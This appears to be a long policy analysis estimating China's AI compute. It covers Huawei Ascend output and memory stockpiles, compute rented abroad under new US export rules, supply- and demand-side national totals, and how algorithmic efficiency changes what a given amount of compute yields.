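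Both results also assume that Huawei keeps making the 910C. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions. The 950DT uses only four HBM stacks, and the 950PR probably uses none. Epoch AI infers from the 950PR's low bandwidth and a purported photograph that its memory is closer to LPDDR, a slower and cheaper type that CXMT already makes in large quantities. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is aiming for about 750,000 units of the 950PR in 2026.

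Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. They seem to have been right about the HBM shortage but to have underestimated how far Huawei could design around it.

### How much of the stockpile remains

Epoch AI estimates how much foreign memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026 by subtracting what it had already used. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Since late 2024, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. At a packaging yield of 80%, these would have used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

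A small error in an assumption can greatly change the estimate of how many memory stacks are left. If the packaging yield were 70% instead of 80%, Huawei would have used 8.7 million stacks, and the rest would be enough for only 150,000 chips.

Epoch AI then adds memory for 150,000 more 910Cs, assuming that smuggling in 2025 let Huawei save that much of its stockpile. The evidence is weak. Two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly sold restricted HBM to China. Epoch AI counts their above-normal revenue as smuggling revenue and converts it into memory at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result "highly speculative". Patel and colleagues thought this route had closed by September 2025, because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal.

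Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 combines these sources of memory.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

Only 16% of these chips would contain Chinese HBM. About a third would depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpiled part of that memory to run out during 2026.

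### Comparing estimates of Huawei's output

Published figures for Huawei's output vary widely, partly because some count dies and others count finished chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies. Each 910C uses two dies, so the 910Cs would need 1.2 million good dies, which is compatible with the 1.6 million figure. Someone who mistook the dies for finished chips could overstate the plan by a factor of two or more.

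The table compares the main estimates. All of them appear to count finished chips, but it is unclear whether the US Commerce Department's figure, which McGuire cites, includes chips with dies from TSMC.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | – | 200,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000, with Chinese HBM only |
| McGuire, median scenario | – | 400,000 | 1 million |
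| McGuire, high scenario | – | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | – | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| IDC | – | 812,000 | 572,000 in the first half |

Patel and colleagues' figure for 2024 is about two and a half times the 200,000 910Bs that Blablová and Rahman cite from earlier reporting. For 2025, three estimates are now all roughly 800,000 chips. IDC's count of shipments is probably a more independent check than Epoch AI's estimate, because Epoch AI gets some of its data from SemiAnalysis. McGuire had included 800,000 only as an aggressive assumption and called it double the highest public estimates, although Patel and colleagues had published a slightly higher figure three months earlier.

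The Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips looks much too low as a count of what Huawei sold. It could be more accurate if the department meant only chips with dies made in China, since Huawei was still using dies made by TSMC. No comparable official estimate for 2026 appears to be public.

*Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, a Reuters article by Baptista and Pan, gives IDC's count for the first half of 2026, which provides a test of the forecasts. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. If the first half again accounts for about 37% of the year's shipments, the total for 2026 will be about 1.5 million, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end chips in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei, which is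 also consistent with a Huawei total of 1.5 million.

The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This supports Epoch AI's estimate less than an independent figure would, because half of that estimate is Huawei's reported target for the 950PR. If Huawei misses its target, Epoch AI's estimate will probably be too high as well.

### What stockpiles hide

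Shipments should be close to the number of chips Huawei finishes, since it has little reason to store them. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that the company's chairman, Eric Xu, said it couldn't produce enough to meet demand even within China. But finished chips are a poor measure of current production in Chinese factories. In 2025 Huawei could ship 800,000 Ascends largely because it had bought dies and memory in earlier years.

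The opposite error is also possible, because SMIC may be producing dies that Huawei can't yet use. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, far more chips than the HBM supply would allow. If they were right, Huawei probably ended the year with more than a million unused dies. By the same arithmetic, it had almost none left if McGuire is right that SMIC made few or no dies.

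Huawei's shipments in 2025 would look the same whether or not it had a million spare dies. But if it had them, it could turn a large delivery of smuggled HBM into as many as 500,000 more 910Cs, less packaging losses, without starting another wafer. Otherwise, it would have to wait for SMIC to make more dies.

New teardowns could help decide between the two. If 910Cs sold in late 2026 contain SMIC dies from 2025, SMIC was making them in volume before the TSMC stock ran out. If they still contain only TSMC dies, McGuire's view would become more likely. TechInsights or another laboratory would need chips from several batches and customers, because Huawei may supply different parts to different buyers.

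### Peak speed and useful performance

Epoch AI converts its estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 into 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million H100e it expects Nvidia to produce. The conversion uses peak speeds, but in practice an Ascend can lag an H100 by more than its specifications suggest.

According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C delivers 60% of the H100's inference performance. Its peak speed on paper is 76% of the H100's, so the share of peak speed it reached in this test was about four-fifths of the share the H100 reached. The report is second-hand and omits the models and settings DeepSeek used. DeepSeek also ran the test before it adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips, so current software may use them more efficiently.

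Software can matter as much as the chip. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements in which one Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second on each chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another, at the same speed per user. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so a single test of an Ascend may partly measure how much effort the testers put into tuning it.

The 60% figure doesn't apply to training. Tom's Hardware calls long-term reliability in training a critical weakness of Chinese processors. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, couldn't complete a run, and returned to Nvidia chips. An analyst should therefore assume that a training run on Ascends reaches a lower share of peak speed than one on Nvidia chips, unless there is evidence that the developer has solved these problems.

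Even the peak speed depends on the number format. The Ascend 950 performs 1 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits, half as many as the H100, and 2 × 10^15 at 4 bits. Its 4-bit speed nearly matches the H100's 8-bit speed, which may be why Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the faster H200. Epoch AI compares the Ascend 950 and the H100 at 8 bits.

By that measure the 950 is weaker than the 910C, but it is faster for some work. The 910C doesn't natively support the 8-bit format that many AI models now use, so Epoch AI derives the 910C's 0.76 H100e rating from 16-bit speeds. If the 910C has to run an 8-bit model at 16 bits, it performs about 0.75 × 10^15 operations per second, compared with the 950's 1 × 10^15.

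The two versions of the 950 also count equally in H100e because they share the same processor dies, but the 950PR can read only 1.6 terabytes per second from memory, while the 950DT can read 4. When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, which mostly requires arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token at a time, reading its weights from memory again at each step. Reading 96 gigabytes would take a 950PR about 60 milliseconds and a 950DT about 24. A count in H100e therefore overstates how useful the 750,000 950PRs would be for producing long answers, and probably for training too.

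### Production after the stockpiles

Once the foreign memory runs out, Huawei's output will depend mainly on how quickly CXMT can increase HBM production. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will go from devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

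Timing matters especially when capacity is growing this fast. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches these capacities only at the end of each year, and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. These two adjustments cut its estimate of the chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

On this basis, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone could support about 1 million H100e of Huawei chips in 2028, about eight times as much as it expects from Chinese HBM in 2026. The 2028 figure is only slightly higher than the 880,000 H100e that Epoch expects in 2026 from all sources of memory. Huawei could produce more by smuggling HBM or by making more chips with slower memory.

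Better chips could also raise Huawei's output of compute, and some may arrive sooner than expected. McGuire expected the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026, Huawei said it would launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, but Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same SMIC process as the 950. Most of the gain would then have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. By the yield formula, doubling the 950's die area to 800 mm² at 0.26 defects per square centimeter would reduce the share of working dies from 35% to 12%.

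## Adding compute rented abroad and reaching a national total

Chinese developers also use chips that never enter China. An engineer in Shanghai can send code and data to a data center in Malaysia, train a model on Nvidia chips there and download the finished weights. Chinese import counts don't include those chips, and a satellite search of China won't find the building. Satellite images of Malaysia might show the building but not who was using it, and a list of chips by owner would credit the chips to the cloud company.

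A Chinese company can reserve an entire cluster abroad for years under a lease, or rent a few chips by the hour through an ordinary cloud account. It can sign either contract through a foreign subsidiary, which may keep the parent's name off it. Buying the chips is harder, because American rules require a license to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even through a subsidiary elsewhere. As the rules tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips probably went on to China, but many stayed and served Chinese customers remotely.

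### Documented cases

The Shanghai start-up INF Tech got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia through a deal worth about $100 million, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The Indonesian operator bought the 32 racks of chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

Larger companies have much bigger contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Tencent will also use 6,000 chips in Indonesia. Nscale, a British company, has leases worth about $3 billion with Chinese customers, including Tencent and ByteDance. SemiAnalysis estimates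 that ByteDance's largest Oracle cluster, also in Southeast Asia, could reach the equivalent of 250,000 Nvidia B300 chips by mid-2026.

The table converts these sizes at 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip.

| Chinese customer | Location | Reported size | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 chips | 5,800 |
| Tencent, through Nscale | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000, or 30,000 if each is a two-chip unit |
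| Moonshot (in talks) | Europe | Clusters of 8,000 or more chips | 20,000 or more per cluster |
| Tencent, through Oracle | Southeast Asia | 100,000 chips | Up to 250,000 |
| ByteDance, through Oracle | Southeast Asia | 250,000 B300-equivalents (projected) | 625,000 |

Most of these sizes come from unnamed sources, and some describe contracts or plans, so fewer chips may be running. The White House has also said that the Chinese developer Moonshot used Blackwell chips at a facility in Thailand, but Tom's Hardware doesn't give the facility's size.

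Chinese companies have rented chips from American cloud companies too. ServerNews cites reports that they have used Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds since at least 2023 and that ByteDance was renting from Oracle by 2024. Data centers in the Middle East have sold similar access, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields, but the largest documented contracts are in Southeast Asia.

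### The legal position

Until November 2026, renting compute abroad was mostly legal. American export rules cover goods, software and technology, and Freshfields explains that they did not generally cover using a chip remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the rules, had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

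Congress has tried to change this through the Remote Access Security Act. According to Senator McCormick's office (2025), the bill would let the Commerce Department require a license when, for example, a Chinese firm wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips overseas. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill was still waiting for a Senate vote in late July, and WilmerHale called it "proposed" in mid-November, although ServerNews had described the House vote as if the ban were already in force.

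The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted without the new law. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the supplier knows the site will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed if their owner later starts serving such a customer. Data centers that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license.

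The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100e. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that digitally linked sites count together if they share work as one system. The rule also covers data centers that train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so hiring an intermediary to run the job does not avoid it.

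Some legal routes remain. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for TikTok users, so a company like ByteDance could keep many chips abroad to run them. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the company also used those chips to train language models. The rule appears not to cover chips that never left the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers in other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

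The rule may also face legal challenges. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited large-scale rentals to Chinese companies, a claim Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

In early November, Chinese companies were rushing to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). But by December, The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports, Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to domestic suppliers. Rented compute can therefore disappear much faster than chips a country owns, so an estimate should list it separately and date the figure.

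### Who holds the records

Cloud providers' records are the best evidence of remote use. They show who pays each bill and how many chips each customer uses, although the customer may be a subsidiary or reseller. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made providers check their customers' identities, but never put it into effect.

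The November rule will create some of these records. Exporters are expected to obtain and keep evidence of a foreign data center's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center refuses to supply this evidence, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. American companies can receive chips in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a license, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says they must report monthly. These records could reveal rentals far too small to find by satellite, since 760 H100e would need less than a megawatt.

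Other companies and governments hold useful records. Nvidia requires Southeast Asian companies that want to become its cloud partners to use its tracking software, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia has also reportedly told partners worldwide that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, which would cap the Chinese share under new contracts at 49%. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A bill described in IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but would not require them to.

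Most of these records would reach the American government, not the public. Independent analysts mostly have to use leaked leases, tender documents and company accounts. Accounts can show that a provider has a large contract without naming the customer, and to convert the contract's value into a chip count, an analyst also needs to know its length and the rental price per chip.

### The supply-side total

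*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria's supply-side estimate in ChinaTalk, adds compute rented abroad to the chips inside China, for a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Channel | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
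| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Huawei accounts for just over three-quarters of the Chinese-designed compute. Using Epoch AI's higher median estimate for smuggling would add about 200,000 H100e to the total.

Remote access is the largest channel and, in Zakaria's view, the least certain. He estimated a range for each known overseas project, and the biggest variable was ByteDance's Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. He added ranges for other data centers in America, Europe and Asia, based partly on tender documents, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered deals. A simulation drew repeatedly from all these ranges to produce the median.

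*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. Its upper bound seems to be the cloud compute left over after American laboratories have rented theirs, which is the most Chinese customers could conceivably use rather than what they probably use. According to the post, a figure near 670,000 is more likely. Substituting that for Zakaria's median would reduce the national total to about 2.5 million.

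Zakaria's interval for the total is almost exactly the one produced by adding up the four lower bounds and the four upper bounds. That would be right if all the errors went in the same direction. If they were independent, they would partly cancel, and the interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. The wider interval may still be sensible, because some errors are probably shared and the simulation can't account for unknown channels. ChinaTalk says it is confident only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude.

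A reader of the article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. If this is a 16-bit figure, like the industry ministry's total for June 2026, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. That is fairly close to the 1.8 million total for Zakaria's three channels inside China, although it isn't clear whether officials count smuggled chips.

### The demand-side total

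Nick Corvino approached the same question for ChinaTalk by estimating how much work China's chips have to do. He added up the needs of chatbots, business customers, video generation, surveillance and other uses, and concluded that meeting them all takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously. The largest category is business use through programming interfaces, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino derived that figure from American usage, assuming China has about 40% as much.

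Inference chips can't run at full load all the time, since demand varies. Corvino assumed they run at 55% of capacity, so serving users takes 431,000 H100e.

For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised that by half because he thinks Chinese developers underreport. He then estimated the annual needs of five major developers, ten medium-sized ones, five state or military organizations, and work such as video models and driving simulation. The total was about 298 million H100e-hours. He assumed that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, or 2,336 hours per chip, so China would need about 128,000 H100e for training.

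Corvino then estimated the whole stock by assuming that only 20% of China's chips are in operation at any moment:

national total = (431,000 + 128,000) / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

He chose 20% from conversations and published discussion, and considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible.

| Share of the fleet in operation | National total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million H100e |
| 20% | 2.8 million H100e |
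| 30% | 1.9 million H100e |

Corvino says that each percentage point of utilization changes the total by about 186,000, but that is an average over the whole range. Going from 10% to 11% lowers the total by about 500,000, while going from 29% to 30% lowers it by only about 60,000. The 36.8% utilization rate reported for China in 2025, which probably doesn't cover all its chips, would give a total of 1.5 million.

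The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 128,000 training chips already include an allowance for eight idle months a year, and the 20% figure allows again for chips "between runs". The 55% load on inference chips could also overlap with the 20% figure. If 20% is the share of the fleet's capacity doing useful work, the numerator should be the 237,000 H100e of continuous inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training, and the total would be only 1.4 million.

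Other evidence suggests that demand could be much higher. Another reader cited an official claim that China processes 140 trillion tokens a day and calculated that this would take 7.3 million H100e, the same result that Corvino's own conversion rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour gives. But that rate may be far too low for the average Chinese workload. In the SemiAnalysis tests of one Nvidia system, each chip produced 7 to 33 million tokens an hour depending on the software, though those chips may be faster than an H100. The official count may also include many tokens that take little compute to process.

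### Why the agreement proves little

Zakaria and Corvino didn't share their numbers until both had finished, so neither adjusted his estimate to match the other's. Corvino still acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. His estimate would have been 3.7 million if he had assumed that 15% of the fleet was in operation, or 2.2 million at 25%, and both percentages were within his range. Because his estimate could vary that much, the agreement to within a few percent is mostly luck.

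The estimates may also be less consistent with each other than their totals suggest. If Zakaria is right, Chinese companies pay to rent about a million of the 2.8 million H100e, and they are unlikely to leave four-fifths of that idle. If they used the rented chips half the time, those chips would supply about 513,000 of the 559,000 H100e that Corvino says China needs. The 1.8 million H100e inside China would then be almost entirely idle, which is hard to reconcile with reports of shortages. Either China needs more compute than Corvino estimates, or it rents less than Zakaria estimates.

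### Errors of addition

An analyst who adds the channels together can count the same chips twice. For example, Alibaba may have used Megaspeed's chips in Southeast Asia, some of which investigators suspect went to China. Including both the suspected diversion and Alibaba's leases could mean counting those chips under smuggling and again under remote access. Chinese cloud companies can also rent chips abroad and sublet them to customers in China, so the same cluster might appear in three companies' contracts.

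China's share of world compute also depends on whether rented compute is counted. Zakaria cites a world total of 20 million H100e, so China would have about 14% with rented compute and 9% without it. Anyone who credits China with the rented million H100e has to subtract them from the total for the country whose companies own them.

Zakaria doesn't deduct chips that no longer work, but the effect on this estimate is probably small. Even if every lawfully imported A100 and A800 had failed, the total would fall by about 100,000 H100e, or less than 4%.

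Delays between the sale and use of chips matter more because China's stock is growing quickly. At the official growth rate of 177% a year, a four-month delay would leave the number of chips running about 29% below the number sold. Zakaria's total also mixes dates, since his counts for several smaller Chinese chipmakers stop around mid-2025.

Even an exact count in H100e would give some chips too much or too little weight. Zakaria points out that the H20, despite its low rating, may be better than an H100 at inference because of its fast memory. If each of China's roughly 1.5 million H20s counted as a full H100, the national total for inference would be about 4.1 million H100e instead of 2.8 million.

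Networking has the opposite effect for many Chinese chips. Using more chips in a training run increases the communication between them, which makes it harder to compensate for weaker chips with larger numbers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, suggested that China could do this with four or ten times as many chips, in a podcast discussed in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia's link between chips is over ten times as fast as the standard connection used with Huawei's 910C. A newer Huawei network reaches less than half the speed of Nvidia's.

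### From a national stock to one training run

A frontier training run depends less on how many chips China has than on how many one developer can use together. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained* found that China added at least a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000. But many went to companies and local governments that bought them speculatively and put them in scattered, low-quality data centers. Compute is more concentrated in the United States. According to one estimate cited in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

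Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He left out rented chips because Chinese companies don't own them. At 2.5 H100e per B300, his forecast is 800,000 H100e, with an interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million.

| Channel | Forecast for 2026 | What has happened since |
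|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports of H200s (60%) | 480,000 H100e | Sales of roughly 80,000 in the quarter to 25 October |
| Ascends made in China (25%) | 200,000 H100e | Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 in 2026, using both Chinese and foreign parts |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through proxies (15%) | 120,000 H100e | No reliable total yet |

Grunewald has so far greatly overestimated H200 sales to China. In April the US Commerce Secretary confirmed that Nvidia had still earned nothing from them, according to AI Central. He seems to have underestimated Huawei, which expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

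These errors largely cancel. H200 sales and Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei add up to about 960,000 H100e, well inside Grunewald's interval even before counting smuggled chips. His channels also leave out other Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba and Baidu could supply about a million chips in 2026 and Cambricon 300,000. If these chips are no faster than the models in Zakaria's count, they would add roughly 220,000 H100e.

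But the 480,000 H200s would have been much easier to build into a frontier training cluster than the same number of H100e in Ascends, because Nvidia's software and networking are better. Grunewald wrote that his total would be enough to train about six Grok 4-scale models at once, which assumes that a few developers would get most of the chips.

Corvino's training estimate implies much less activity. His figure for all of China is 298 million H100e-hours in a year, divided among at least 20 organizations. Training Grok 4 at a third of peak speed would take about 210 million H100e-hours, so the national total would cover only 1.4 such runs. If he is roughly right, no Chinese developer trained a model on the scale of Grok 4.

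Some of the overseas leases are large enough to change this. The 100,000 chips that Tencent is leasing from Oracle could train a model on Grok 4's scale in about five weeks, if they were all B300s, ran at a third of their peak speed and were used for nothing else. Tencent would also have to use them as one cluster, but the reported deal covers several data centers.

The delay in communicating with overseas chips seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle to Chinese developers using them for large training runs. The chips exchange data mainly with each other, inside the data center, and the engineers in China only need to send instructions and collect results. Zakaria, however, cites the delay as a reason to doubt that such runs are feasible. A reader suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger barrier.

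Recent reports also suggest that developers depend on rented chips for training. Telepolis reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models in Southeast Asian data centers. After the November rule, the Chinese developer Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, according to The Straits Times, and Moonshot warned that losing overseas compute could lengthen its major release cycle from six months to more than a year.

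## Why the same compute yields different capability

Developers get different amounts of capability from the same compute, so even an exact count of the operations in a rival's training run wouldn't show how capable the resulting model is. The differences can be larger than the errors in a good chip count. Analysts account for these differences by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute.

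The baseline method has an efficiency of 1. If a developer needs only a third of the baseline's compute to reach the same test score, its efficiency is 3, and a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The same run gets a much higher value against a baseline of 2012 methods than against one of 2025 methods.

### Where efficiency comes from

One reason is the model's architecture. A dense model uses all its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so it needs less compute than a dense model of the same size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) puts this efficiency gain at about a factor of two, based on earlier studies.

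Better data can reduce the compute needed by more than better model design does. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, attributes the improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better data and larger scale, with few changes in architecture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the effects of data and model design separately. They chose a published design and a public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that careful filtering of data may help large models less, because large models have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well.

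Separately measured gains don't simply multiply. Multiplying these two would give a factor of 44, but moving from the 2019 combination to the 2025 one saved a factor of only about 15. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several design improvements, the total gain was 7.9 times, whereas multiplying the individual gains gave 21.7. An analyst who multiplies the savings a laboratory claims for each technique will therefore probably overestimate the laboratory's efficiency.

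Lower numerical precision saves time, but the training run still needs the same number of operations. The H100e already uses 8-bit speeds, so raising the efficiency factor for 8-bit training would count the gain twice.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The model attempts tasks, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and training rewards the successful attempts. Developers use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The extra compute these models use for each answer can substitute for training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost much more to run.

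### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

For a published model, an analyst can usually estimate pretraining compute without knowing anything about the chips:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 represents about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. For mixture-of-experts models, the analyst counts only the parameters active for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does the same. The rule leaves out reinforcement learning.

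| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2024 | July 2024 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

Meta used about 11.5 times as much compute to train Llama as DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, but Llama wasn't better. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares four open models after pretraining only. DeepSeek's model got the best scores on most benchmarks, and was much better than Llama at code, mathematics and multilingual tasks. DeepSeek ran the comparison itself, but if the results are fair, it was at least 11.5 times as efficient as Meta on those tests.

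If mixture-of-experts designs improve efficiency by about a factor of two, architecture probably explains only part of the difference. Using Llama as the baseline also makes DeepSeek look better. A commenter on an analysis by MIRI, an American AI safety research institute, said the developer of Llama 3.1 405B is widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for the model's poor efficiency. The two releases were only five months apart, so attributing the whole difference to progress over time would imply an absurd gain of about 350-fold per year.

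DeepSeek's disclosed chip-hours provide a check on the training formula used earlier for Grok 4. At full 8-bit speed, 2.788 million H800-hours would provide 2 × 10^25 operations, but DeepSeek's run used about 17% of that peak. An outsider who knew the chip-hours but assumed a third of peak speed would have overestimated the training compute by a factor of two.

DeepSeek has since improved its models without much more pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, only about 15% more than V3. V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on an index of ten benchmarks on which GPT-4 scored 21.5. The full post also reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model cost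 more to run because it produced many more tokens per answer.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for 55 days at an estimated cost of $5.6 million. That figure is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It leaves out the cost of earlier research, trial runs, salaries, data and buying the chips. If each chip cost $30,000, about the price of an H200 in the Megaspeed records, the 2,048 chips would have cost $61 million before networking or buildings.

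The $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of renting chips for the final run, but not of what another developer would have to spend to reach the same point. It is also a poor guide to the size of DeepSeek's whole program, because a laboratory needs many more chips to test ideas, train other models and serve users.

The cluster's small size matters more to an outside observer, because 2,048 H800s would draw only about 2 megawatts, well below Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt minimum for reliable satellite detection. A developer could have trained one of the best open models of 2024 at a site that a satellite search might miss.

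### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of the annual gain in efficiency differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They fitted an equation of this form:

loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective tokens)^β

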